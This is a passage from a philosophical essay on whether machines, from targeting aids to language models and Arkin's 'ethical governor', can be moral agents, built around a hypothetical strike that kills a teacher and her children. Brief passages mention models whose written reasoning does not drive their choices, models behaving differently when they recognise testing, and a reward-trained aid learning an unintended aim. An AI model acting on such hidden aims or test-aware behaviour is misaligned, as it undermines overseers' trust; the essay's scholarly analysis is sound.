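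*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed an earlier evaluation that had judged models deficient. It compared rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people, each setting out what a good analysis of a case should cover. Rubrics from leading models included 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones, and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct considerations overall. How serious the omissions are depends on whether they include something as important as the presence of children in the house.

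The paper treats this as evidence that models can identify morally relevant facts and turn them into moral considerations. These abilities closely match the first two parts of Semler's reasons-responsiveness. The third part, letting the considerations guide a decision, needs different evidence. A model could list the children as a reason against a strike and then recommend the strike anyway. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite studies in which a model's written reasoning did not always cause its choice. They also warn that a model may behave differently if it recognises it is being tested.

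*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral *performance*, producing acceptable answers, from moral *competence*, producing them for appropriate reasons. It discusses the "facsimile problem" that Haas and colleagues warn about, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments. The paper argues that AI agents built on language models still lack the prerequisites for competence, and proposes testing for those prerequisites directly instead of comparing the models' answers with people's.

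*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the models' failures as evidence against robust moral competence. It adds that they lack competence in a stronger sense, if that sense includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. This second conclusion depends partly on how competence is defined. If it requires concern, and concern is a feeling, then an unfeeling system fails however well it reasons. Semler and Véliz disagree about whether moral agency requires feeling.

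Suppose a military asked a language model to review the file on the teacher's house. The model could probably explain why killing her children would be wrong and apply that explanation to a similar case. It would show in writing several of the abilities on Hills's list, none of which the basic targeting aid has. To learn whether the reasons it gave guided its recommendation, researchers could remove the children from the file and see whether the recommendation changed. They could then change something irrelevant, such as the file's reference number, and see whether the recommendation stayed the same.

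Consistent success across many varied cases would be evidence that the model responds to moral reasons in Semler's sense. It would not settle her disagreement with Véliz, since a moral zombie would pass the same tests.

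## The view that machines have moral impact but are not agents

Someone can think the targeting aid did nothing wrong without regarding it as neutral. It made a strike on the teacher's house much more likely, and its makers could have built it differently. Some philosophers therefore give machines an important place in ethics while denying that they are moral agents.

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, complains that the debate seems to offer only a choice between saying that computers are moral agents and saying that morality concerns only the people who use them. She defends a middle position, that computer systems are *moral entities* because the way people build them makes a moral difference, but that they cannot be moral agents by themselves.

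### Intentions that people build into machines

Johnson takes her standard from the philosophy of action, which she condenses into five conditions.

| Condition for an action | The targeting aid |
|---|---|
| The agent has beliefs, desires and an intention to act | No, in Johnson's view |
| Something happens outwardly | A house appears on the list |
| The agent's internal state causes it | The score puts the house there |
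| It has a further effect | The officer orders a strike |
| The effect reaches someone who can be harmed or helped | The strike kills the teacher and her children |

Johnson accepts that computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states. Most of the debate about that condition concerns whether a machine's internal states could be mental, but she thinks the intention to act matters more. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about a woman, and each has a gun within reach. Only John forms an intention to act, and he pulls the trigger. Johnson traces the difference to their freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious.

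Johnson's argument differs from Véliz's, which is about feeling. Semler compares an intention to a plan, and a program could have something like a plan. But Johnson also requires the intention to come from freedom, so on her view a machine that planned every step of an attack would still not be a moral agent.

Some learning programs are non-deterministic, and their defenders suggest that this could amount to freedom. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that machines are free, but such uncertainty does not support Johnson's much stronger conclusion that computers can *never* be independent moral agents.

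Her account of what machines do have is more persuasive. Designers make an artefact respond to certain inputs in certain ways, which gives it a direction that natural objects lack. A landmine, for example, explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. If a child steps on one many years after a battle, neither the designer nor the soldiers who buried it meant to kill that child, yet their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off. A falling rock could kill a child just as automatically, but no human purpose would explain why it fell.

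Johnson applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns which methods work best. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets into the computers. Johnson thinks this changes nothing, because the program learns in the way its designer programmed it to learn. In Johnson's view, the designer and the user are doing something risky, since they have started a process whose consequences they cannot foresee.

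Johnson concludes that moral evaluation should cover the designer, the artefact and the user together. In the teacher's case, engineers decided that phone records would count as evidence of who lives at an address. The program applied that decision to an outdated entry, and the officer used the result to choose a target. A description of only the program's behaviour leaves out the people who directed it. She therefore considers such levels of abstraction irrelevant to whether a computer is a moral agent, even if they are useful for other purposes.

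She also thinks it is dangerous to call computers agents, because the word separates what they do from what people did to create them and encourages the belief that technology develops by its own logic, whatever anyone decides. Johnson offers no evidence that people would respond to the word this way. Two years earlier, she and T. M. Powers had themselves called artefacts agents while still holding designers responsible for what artefacts do.

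### Brey's moral factors

Brey's *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014) examines that earlier proposal alongside the work of the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Latour observes that a police officer, a street sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same rule about driving slowly, and he counts all three as agents. Powers and Johnson are a little stricter. They call a speed bump an agent because engineers designed it to slow cars, but not a pothole, which only happens to have that effect.

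Brey agrees that a speed bump is directed at cars, but he thinks the intention belongs to the engineers and traffic controllers. It would be false to say a car slowed down because the speed bump intended it to. The bump also differs in practice from a police officer, because people can argue with the officer or appeal to her conscience but can only rebuild or remove the bump. Brey judges a concept by whether it brings out important features of things without hiding others, and he thinks a concept of agency that covers both the officer and the bump hides too much.

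His alternative is *structural ethics*, which he wants people to practise alongside the usual ethics of individual conduct. Its practitioners study how a network of people and things produces good or bad results, evaluate the arrangement, and recommend changes. To judge whether a surveillance-camera system protects privacy, for example, an analyst would examine the cameras, the software, the operators, the rules the operators follow, and who can enter the room where the images appear.

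A *moral factor* is anything in such a network that helps determine a moral outcome or influences someone's moral behaviour. People are moral factors too, but only they bear responsibility. Brey classifies each factor as positive or negative relative to a principle, so oil on a road is a negative factor for safe driving. The oil is an intentional factor if someone poured it there to cause a crash, and an accidental one if it leaked from a lorry.

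He also separates factors that influence behaviour from those that contribute to an outcome. A flashing dashboard light influences behaviour by getting a driver to fasten her seat belt. A computer network that gives some users extra bandwidth at random produces an unfair outcome, although it doesn't change how anyone behaves.

### The factors behind one strike

Suppose the principle is that the army must not kill civilians, the officer is in a hurry, and his screen does not show how old the phone record is. A structural analysis of the strike on the teacher's house might look like this.

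| Factor | Influence on this strike | Direction | Did anyone intend this influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated phone entry | Linked the teacher's address to a fighter | Negative | No |
| Classifier | Turned the record into a score of 83 | Negative | No |
| Cut-off of 80 | Let the house onto the list | Negative | No, but someone could foresee errors like it |
| Ranking | Put the house fifth, so the officer reached it that day | Negative | No |
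| Count of nearby phones | Predicted one civilian death instead of four | Negative | No |
| Screen | Hid the age of the record | Negative | No |
| Pressure to work fast | Discouraged the officer from checking | Negative | No |
| Rule that a person must approve | Gave the officer a chance to stop the strike | Positive, though it failed here | Yes |
| Officer | Approved the strike | Negative | No, he meant to kill a fighter |
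| Bomb | Killed the family | Negative | No |

The classifier affects the outcome only by influencing what the officer does. If engineers installed the same classifier in an autonomous weapon, it would contribute to the outcome directly, because no human decision would come between the score and the bomb. Brey's scheme therefore distinguishes a decision aid from an autonomous weapon without settling whether either is an agent.

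However, his category of accidental factors is too broad. Both the outdated entry and the cut-off count as accidental relative to the principle, because nobody wanted to list the teacher. The outdated entry was an oversight, but whoever chose 80 as the cut-off could have estimated how many civilians the list would contain. The scheme needs a further category for harm that someone foresaw and accepted.

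The table also doesn't show which factors mattered most. To find out, an analyst can imagine changing them one at a time. Correcting the phone entry would have removed the house from the list. A cut-off of 85 would have done so too, but it would also have let more fighters escape. Without the ranking, the officer might still have approved the strike, but on another day. Showing him the age of the record might have made him suspicious and would have taken almost no effort. An army could use comparisons like these to decide what to change first.

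Brey hopes that structural analysis will also help divide responsibility when many people contributed to a harm. It can identify who may be responsible, but a person with more influence is not necessarily more at fault. The engineer who designed the screen may have affected the decision more than an officer who ignored his own doubts, yet be less to blame.

### Whether having a designer rules out agency

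Bringsjord holds that robots cannot be moral agents because people program them. Simon (2020), in *A Lack Intentionality of and Free Will in Robots*, places Bringsjord's example of the robot PERI within a larger argument that people should fear what some of us may do with robots, not the robots themselves. Sullins replies that upbringing and brain chemistry shape people too. This reply leaves room for a narrower objection, that some ways of shaping a mind might undermine responsibility while others do not.

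Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that robots with consciousness, emotions and the capacity to reflect on their values might still not be responsible for what they do, because of how they acquired these abilities. They note that critics usually name an ability that robots lack, and roboticists then promise to add it to the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume that engineers will eventually succeed.

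Their argument relies on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day and enjoys almost every minute. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that many other things matter more to her. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully approves of her new way of life when she thinks about it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though their minds are now alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

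Hakli and Mäkelä think that programming a robot is more like brainwashing someone than like bringing up a child. For them, the difference is whether the agent can get rid of the values that others gave it. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his father's outlook and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he questions his values, gives up nearly all of them and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could do the same with the goals its engineers built in.

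Unlike a robot, Beth had earlier values for the dean to destroy. Mele anticipates this difference by imagining a devil who creates an agent with unshakeable values from the start. Mele thinks these values are also compelled, even though the devil had no earlier values to override.

### Goals that nobody wrote

Hakli and Mäkelä extend the argument to learning systems, even though nobody writes their behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a program tries different actions, and a numerical reward makes the successful ones more likely in future. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that such a program can surprise its designers. But they argue that it must still have some objective, such as maximising its reward, or it would have no motivation to do anything, even to learn. People supply that objective, and the program cannot discard it.

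This describes training better than it describes the finished program. Engineers use the reward to adjust the program's settings, and afterwards the program can run without it. The program's tendencies may also differ from what the engineers wanted. If they reward a targeting aid whenever an officer approves its recommendation, it might learn an aim that nobody gave it, such as favouring houses that look like convincing targets on a screen.

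Hakli and Mäkelä can answer that, on Mele's account, a value can be compelled without anyone doing the compelling, so an accident of training could undermine a machine's autonomy just as a programmer could. But this makes the machine's situation look more like a human being's. Many parents could not stop loving their children if they tried, probably largely because of evolution. People still hold parents responsible for what they do out of that love, so having some unshakeable values can't be enough to excuse anyone.

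The objection also would not apply to a machine that could reconsider even its deepest goals, although people had engineered it. Other machines would then fail to qualify as moral agents because they lack this ability, not because somebody made them. Roboticists could promise to add the ability to the next generation.

Hakli and Mäkelä presented their 2016 argument as support for a common intuition, not as a proof. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they claim more firmly that products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires. They add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either. They also reject the proposal that a person and a machine could together form a morally responsible "hybrid" agent. On their view, the officer cannot pass a share of his responsibility to the aid by treating it as a teammate.

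In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) draws a related distinction between a weapon that acts autonomously and a weapon that has autonomy. A weapon that acts autonomously works without supervision but within limits that people set, and Bellaby holds people responsible for it even when several layers of learned behaviour separate them from a decision. A weapon that had autonomy could reflect on its instructions and disagree with them, which Bellaby thinks would make it too unpredictable for military use. If so, armies have a strong reason not to build the kind of weapon that would be the best candidate for moral agency.

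### Dennett on HAL

Daniel Dennett denies that the machines of his day were morally responsible, but he thinks a future one might be. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), an essay that first appeared in 1997, discusses the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. To convict someone of murder, a court has to find a guilty mind, which can consist of a purpose or a belief. Dennett points out that the law does not require remorse or any other emotion, so murderers who feel nothing can still be convicted. He therefore does not share Himma's view that accountability requires a capacity for shame.

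Dennett's example of an existing machine is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He credits the win to Deep Blue and not to its engineers, because none of them found the winning moves, just as Kasparov's teachers didn't win his games. But no one could blame Deep Blue for anything, since it can only play chess and cannot even consider cheating.

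Dennett holds that moral responsibility requires *higher-order intentionality*, which includes beliefs about one's beliefs and desires about one's desires. For example, a soldier who wants revenge may wish that he didn't, and that wish may stop him from shooting a prisoner. Giving Deep Blue more to do would therefore not be enough to make it responsible. Deep Blue monitors itself a little to avoid searching the same sequence of moves twice, but Dennett gives it no credit for this, since the designers fixed the policy and the program cannot examine or change it.

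A targeting aid can do far more harm than a chess program, but it does no better on this test. It may attach a margin of error to its score, which looks slightly like a belief about a belief. But if it calculates the margin by a fixed formula, it can't question that formula, just as Deep Blue can't question its search policy. A language model is a harder case, since it can write that it doubts its own recommendation and then revise it. Dennett raises a similar problem about HAL's declared enthusiasm for the mission. Anything capable of meaning such a statement could also say it insincerely, so the words alone don't show whether the system means them.

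HAL, as the film presents it, has higher-order attitudes. Dennett therefore considers the excuses a defence lawyer might offer for a human, including insanity, brainwashing and duress. In his view, training counts as brainwashing if the agent can no longer think for itself, meaning that new evidence and good reasons can no longer change its mind.

Dennett's view conflicts with Hakli and Mäkelä's because his test concerns what an agent can do now, while theirs concerns its past. He imagines a machine whose programmers have given it a complete set of false memories. If it had exactly the capabilities and dispositions of a real person, he thinks it should have the same moral standing.

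Beth's case shows how much the choice of test matters. Her history explains why the dean wronged her, but it less clearly excuses her if, years later, she steals a colleague's ideas while fully able to see why she shouldn't. Dennett's test handles that case better, and it doesn't rule out a machine just because someone built it.

### Wandmacher's bright line

Moor's typology includes weaker ethical agents, such as a watch or a cockpit alarm. He rejected two claims that would draw a bright line between these machines and human beings. The first is that only full ethical agents are agents at all, and the second is that no machine could have the features that ethical agency requires. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor was wrong to reject the first claim. Wandmacher leaves open the possibility of a moral machine, but it would have to be a full moral agent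 rather than merely model moral behaviour.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, offer reasons that support a similar view. In their account, a machine whose only moral feature is that it can help or harm people may be safe, and a cash machine that pays out the right amount is reliable, but calling it honest is like a child calling a favourite toy good. A rich politician can give to charity out of kindness or for a photograph, but a cash machine cannot have better or worse motives for counting banknotes.

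Sison and Redín extend the criticism to Moor's explicit ethical agents. Such machines can choose the means to a goal but not the goal itself, and they work in one limited field, whereas morality concerns every part of life. A targeting aid that ranks a house lower as expected deaths rise fits this description. The point about limited fields is weaker against a language model, which can discuss a military strike in one conversation and a sick relative in the next.

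An advantage of Wandmacher's view is that building a few rules into a machine cannot make it a moral agent. The view has more trouble accounting for dogs and toddlers, who act without being full moral agents. He could say that they are agents but not *ethical* agents, though a machine might then also be an agent in the way a toddler is.

Brey suggests an intermediate category, the *quasi-moral agent*. Such a system can deliberate about right and wrong, and people expect it to behave well, but it cannot be fully responsible because it lacks free will and the capacity to feel praise or blame. The term would be useful if engineers produced some of the relevant abilities long before others, which may well happen.

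### What depends on the word

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that societies have to decide, rather than discover, whether AI should have the status of a moral agent, because they construct both their machines and their ethical systems. It is therefore important to know what people would do differently if they called a targeting aid a moral factor instead of a mindless moral agent.

Floridi and Sanders might call an adaptive aid evil, while Brey would call it a negative factor, but none of them would blame it. All three would let engineers repair it or switch it off, and would hold designers to their duties. The choice between the two views would mainly affect what an inquiry examines.

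| Question for an inquiry | If it looks for mindless moral agents | If it looks for moral factors |
|---|---|---|
| Does a learning classifier count? | Yes, at a suitable level of abstraction | Yes |
| Does a frozen classifier count? | Usually not | Yes |
| Do the phone entry and the screen count? | No | Yes |
| What does it conclude about the software? | Whether its actions stayed within a moral threshold | How it influenced the result, together with the people and things around it |

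Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, an army could turn its software from an agent into a non-agent just by freezing it. An inquiry into moral factors would treat both versions the same way and would also find the outdated phone entry, which was the easiest thing to fix.

Philosophers call a case where no person is at fault for a harm a responsibility gap. In such a case, an inquiry could identify the software as the source of the harm by calling it an agent. It could also do so in Brey's terms, by reporting that the classifier was a major cause and that nobody had been careless. The choice of word would matter more if a court or a manufacturer took "agent" to mean that someone other than the manufacturer should pay, which neither Floridi and Sanders nor Brey intend.

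Neither term quite fits systems that people can talk to. An officer who disagrees with a classifier has to ask an engineer to correct the data or change the program, whereas he may only have to explain to a language model why he disagrees. A language model is therefore closer to Brey's police officer than to his speed bump, at least in how people can influence it. An army that used one would have to find out whether a determined officer could persuade it to recommend a bad strike as easily as he could persuade it not to.

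## Machines that follow moral rules, and whether they can act for moral reasons

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used US Army funding to write a program meant to make autonomous weapons obey the laws of war. Researchers generally credit this program, the *ethical governor*, as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. A similar program could check a targeting aid's recommendations before an officer saw them.

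### How the ethical governor works

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a component that sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. The weapon cannot fire until the governor has checked the proposed attack. The component is named after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits.

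The weapon's sensors report what the target seems to be and how certain the identification is. The governor turns this and other data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". Commanders decide before the mission how much certainty an attack requires. If the identification is less certain than that, the weapon may not attack the target, but it can move to get a better look.

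The governor then compares the statements with two sets of rules. A *prohibition* forbids an attack, for example on a hospital or outside the mission area. An *obligation* requires one, for example on any enemy convoy. The governor suppresses the attack if any prohibition applies. If none does, it still suppresses the attack unless an obligation applies, so an attack that the rules allow but do not require does not go ahead.

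The last step is a damage estimate. The governor picks the most effective weapon on board and tries different positions for releasing it. It rejects any position that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the fewest expected deaths and the least damage to buildings. If the damage is still too great for a target of that importance, it tries a less effective weapon. The prototype used these limits:

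| Military importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If no combination of weapon and position is acceptable, the governor suppresses the attack and reports which rule prevented it, so that the weapon or its commander can make another plan.

Arkin and colleagues call the values in the table purely hypothetical. Any real values would reflect someone's view of how many bystander casualties a target justifies, as the cut-off for a targeting list does.

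### What the researchers built and tested

The researchers tested the governor on a simulated drone whose control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers are at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside the permitted zone, but the governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark and suppresses the attack. In another, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, although the people in the taxi may die.

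These tests show that the logic works when it has the right facts, but not that a real weapon could get the facts right, which the researchers describe as a major assumption of their work. In the strike on the teacher's house, for example, a score of 83 would be enough if the army required 80% certainty and obliged the weapon to attack fighters. No prohibition would protect an ordinary house, and an estimate of one civilian death might well fall within the limit, in which case the governor would let the attack through.

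*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion prototype called the responsibility advisor. Before a mission, it notifies operators that they are morally responsible for it and prompts them to accept this by entering their names. One person can cancel an attack, but two are needed to override the governor when it blocks one. The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab also lists a paper on an "ethical adaptor", which modifies a robot's behaviour using a model of moral emotions.

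It is unclear whether any of this was used in a real weapon. Paul Hyman, a science writer, quotes Arkin as saying that researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback". In an interview with Weng, Arkin said his group had developed a version of the governor for health care, which suggests the design isn't specific to weapons.

### A weapon without fear or anger

Arkin argues that a robot could break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, though he does not expect it to behave perfectly in battle. Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* supports this claim with a 2006 study by the US Army's Surgeon General of troops in the Iraq war. The study found what Howard calls staggering numbers of soldiers who admitted war crimes or had seen unreported ones, and of soldiers who did not know what counted as a war crime.

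A robot feels no hunger, fatigue or anger over the death of a friend. It also has no life of its own to protect, so it can hold its fire when in doubt, while a frightened soldier might reasonably shoot first. The governor enforces this caution by suppressing an attack unless every condition holds.

Howard's main example is the US attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. He argues that a drone with Arkin's governor would not have fired on its own, because its rules would have included the hospital's coordinates or the protected symbol on the roof. This is plausible only if someone had entered the right coordinates or the sensors had recognised the symbol. The strike on the school in Minab reportedly resulted from outdated coordinates, and a governor would enforce an outdated list of protected places just as strictly as a current one. Howard also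 grants that another army could make firing the default.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser distinguish three kinds of mistake. A soldier makes an empirical mistake if he takes a camera for a gun, and a practical one if he aims correctly but reacts too late. He makes a moral mistake if he knows all the facts and still weighs them wrongly. They accept that machines might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. It would be hard to defend sending the soldier instead of the machine.

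Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres go further and argue that autonomous weapons, if sophisticated enough, could become the only ethical means of waging war. But those percentages are invented. The Surgeon General's study measures how soldiers behave, and the governor's simulations give no error rate to compare with that behavior. Arkin's case therefore doesn't yet give us reason to believe that such weapons would do better than soldiers, though it makes the question well worth investigating.

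### Moral judgment without a rulebook

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser published two objections in 2015 that they meant to hold however good the technology became. One is that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if people could reduce such judgment to a complete set of rules, which Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think is impossible. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem plainly wrong.

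The governor's cemetery scenario illustrates McDowell's point. The governor spares the mourners only because a cemetery is cultural property. If the same soldiers had buried their friend beside a road, that prohibition would not have applied. Programmers could add a rule about funerals, but they would then have to decide whether it also covered a wedding.

Philosophical Disquisitions replies that machines can learn from examples instead of following principles written by a programmer. Howard is working on such an approach, in which a machine would develop moral habits somewhat as a child does. Arkin objects that nobody could reliably predict such a machine or get it to justify its choices. Howard answers that people are also unpredictable and often invent their justifications afterwards.

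Language models have strengthened the case for learning. They can identify many of the moral considerations that people do, although their record is mixed, and nobody gave them a full list. The objection is therefore weak against machines in general, though it is still strong against the governor.

It also gives no special reason to ban landmines or guided missiles, since nobody expects a mine to exercise moral judgment. The person who buries it has to do that. Similarly, an officer with a targeting aid has to supply the judgment that the aid lacks, which he can do only if he has the time and information to disagree with it.

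### Killing for the right reasons

The other objection is that even a machine that always chose the right target would not choose it for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser favour the view that acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least an attitude of treating something as a reason, and they think machines have neither. Semler disagrees about what is required and holds that a system could respond to reasons without feeling anything.

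Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the objection with two hypothetical soldiers. One joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, but kills only people whom the rules allow him to kill. The other is a sociopath who follows the rules although moral reasons mean nothing to him. They think it would be wrong for a state to make a policy of deploying such people, and that deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong for a similar reason.

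The racist soldier is a poor comparison, because his hatred is what makes him disturbing and a machine does not hate anyone. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom helped invent the objection, later made a related concession in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They admit that the objection "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

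The sociopath resembles a machine more closely. But part of the unease about him may come from expecting him to do something terrible when no rule forbids it. A long record of good behaviour in unfamiliar situations would reduce that worry, for him or for a machine. It would not address the claim that killing without a moral reason is worse even when the results are identical. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat this as a serious consideration that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh.

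They also accept an odd result about landmines. The objection does not apply to an ordinary mine, or to a cruise missile that flies to a target someone has picked, because neither chooses whom to kill. It would apply to a clever mine that recognised children and spared them, because that mine would be choosing whom to kill without having reasons. They reply that the clever mine might still be better overall.

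In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) imagines two states that agree to settle a dispute by sending only robots into an area with no people in it. Madock offers this as a counterexample to objections based on reasons, respect or responsibility, claiming that they would forbid even this war, although nobody would be hurt. But the right-reasons objection doesn't seem to apply here, because it is about machines that decide to kill people, and the robots in this war kill no one.

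The objection can apply to a targeting aid even though a person approves each strike. An officer who studies the file and concludes that the man in it is about to attack has a reason that concerns the man. But if the officer approves the strike after 20 seconds because the aid listed it, nobody has considered whether the man should die, even though a human formally made the decision.

### What soldiers give up to one another

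Skerker and colleagues developed a different objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They start by asking why soldiers may shoot enemy soldiers who have never personally wronged them, and they answer with a *martial contract*. By becoming a soldier, a person gives up the right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and gains permission to target them. The contract is a model of what soldiers owe one another, not an actual agreement. It assumes that soldiers on both sides have equal rights to fight, which some philosophers deny.

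Soldiers can give this permission only to beings that can have duties, that is, those that understand moral rules as moral and can restrain themselves for that reason. Whoever receives the permission cannot transfer it. Someone who lets an accountant see her bank records has not agreed to let the accountant send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

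On this view, a machine cannot hold the permission to kill because it cannot appreciate the value of a life. It has no projects that matter to it and no death to fear. Skerker and colleagues think it is less able to appreciate that value than a sociopath, who at least values his own life. An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs the soldiers it kills, even if it kills only legitimate targets.

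Under the contract, a rifle does not target anyone, because the soldier holding it does. The contract covers a missile officer on a submarine because he chooses the target and can grapple with what he has done, even though he never sees the people he kills. It also covers a soldier with evil motives if he obeys the rules, because it requires only the *capacity* to act for moral reasons, not its use. It would not cover an army of trained dogs, children or sadistic sociopaths.

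Landmines are a harder case for the objection. A soldier who buries a mine does not choose which enemy will step on it. If he still counts as targeting the victim, an officer who launches a weapon to search an area might count as well. Skerker and colleagues concede this for simple autonomous weapons, which they regard as tools. At the other extreme, a machine that understood the value of life could presumably join the contract. The objection therefore applies only to machines in between, which can choose their own targets but do not understand what they are deciding, and it isn't clear where that range begins.

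Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, argues against building autonomous agents for war, whether or not they have human-like capacities. Machines without these capacities should not decide to kill, because they cannot judge morally as humans do or be held responsible. It would be unacceptably cruel to create machines that have these capacities and send them out to kill and be killed.

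When an officer uses a targeting aid, he still selects the target, and he is capable of grasping what a life is worth. That capacity is enough to satisfy the contract, even if he approves a hundred names without thinking. Explaining what is wrong with hurried approval therefore requires another argument, such as the right-reasons objection. The contract also adds little in the teacher's case. As a civilian, she never gave up her right against being targeted, so the strike wrongs her whether a person or a machine selected her house.

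Skerker and colleagues offer the contract mainly to explain why many people find killing by robots grotesque, and they leave open whether the benefits could outweigh the wrong. One of the three says he does not share the feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

### Whether ethics is too personal for a machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2020 that machines cannot be moral at all. Gogoshin (2023) summarises and answers his argument in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow holds that ethics is more personal than engineers assume. He thinks a dilemma may have no answer that is right for everyone, only answers that are right or wrong for a particular person with a particular history. He also considers remorse essential to moral agency.

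In Sparrow's example, a man called Adam has to make an end-of-life decision about his father and asks an app what to do. Most people would think less of Adam for this. In Gogoshin's version, a program called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, time is short, and no person knows him or his father as well as Hal does. He consults Hal and accepts that the decision remains his own. Adam's conduct in this version seems much less objectionable.

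Gogoshin adds that most wrongdoing comes from selfishness, inattention or weakness of will rather than ignorance of what is right. A machine might follow its own advice more easily than a person does. If Hal could do that, Gogoshin sees no reason yet to rule out machines like it as future moral agents.

The revised story is a good defence of Hal as an adviser but a weaker one of Hal as an agent, because Hal could describe Adam's values perfectly without having any itself, as Gogoshin acknowledges. Reliably following its own advice would not make Hal a moral agent either. Arkin's governor always follows its rules, including the one that protects mourners only if they are in a cemetery.

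Because Sparrow's example concerns advice, it is more relevant to a targeting aid than to a landmine or a missile. Yet much of the law of war is meant to be impersonal. Whether an officer may attack a hospital should not depend on his life history. There is more room for personal judgment where the law permits a killing but does not require it. In an example from the political theorist Michael Walzer, a soldier comes across a naked enemy and cannot bring himself to shoot, although the man is a legitimate target. On Sparrow's view, a soldier who killed the man out of spite would still be a moral agent, as long as he was capable of remorse.

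In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow grants that the case for letting weapons choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but he maintains that there is something ethically wrong with the practice.

### Moral agents in a functional sense

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that these weapons cannot commit war crimes and can only malfunction, because people give them their goals. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, allows that a weapon with something like Arkin's governor could be a moral agent, but only in a *functional* sense.

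Misselhorn explains this with Kant's example of a merchant who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, and so acts in accordance with duty but not out of duty. A functional moral agent falls between this merchant and someone who is fair because fairness is right. It has to recognise the morally relevant features of a situation as such, process them, and apply the appropriate norm. But it lacks consciousness, intentionality and the ability to reflect critically on its norms, so it is not responsible for what it does.

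The machine's status as a moral agent also depends on people. Misselhorn imagines a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. The last surviving human would still be a moral agent, but a chatbot that kept running after humanity died out would not, because no one would be left to interpret its output.

This standard is stricter than Floridi and Sanders's because it requires a system to process moral information, not merely cause good or harm. It is debatable whether the governor meets it. Like the basic targeting aid, the governor handles moral rules as it does any others. For example, it checks the prohibition on attacking hospitals in the same way as the prohibition on attacking outside the mission area. It does store moral rules separately, and changing a law of war requires permission from two people. These measures protect important rules from tampering,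 but they don't give the governor any grasp of why the rules are important. Skerker and colleagues similarly doubt that a machine could tell moral rules from rules for matching shirts and ties.

Misselhorn does not think that functional agency entitles a machine to kill. Arkin's governor attacks only when it finds an obligation to do so, and he derives these obligations from military necessity, which he divides into five grades. Misselhorn replies that moral duties do not come in grades, and that destroying one convoy will hardly decide a war. If killing in war is at most permissible, someone has to decide whether to kill, and she thinks it is wrong to leave that choice to a machine.

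This is a sharp criticism of the governor's list of obligations, which makes the program treat a commander's order as a duty. The general claim that soldiers never have a duty to kill is less convincing, because a soldier who could stop a massacre only by shooting the gunman might well have one.

### One decision reached in two ways

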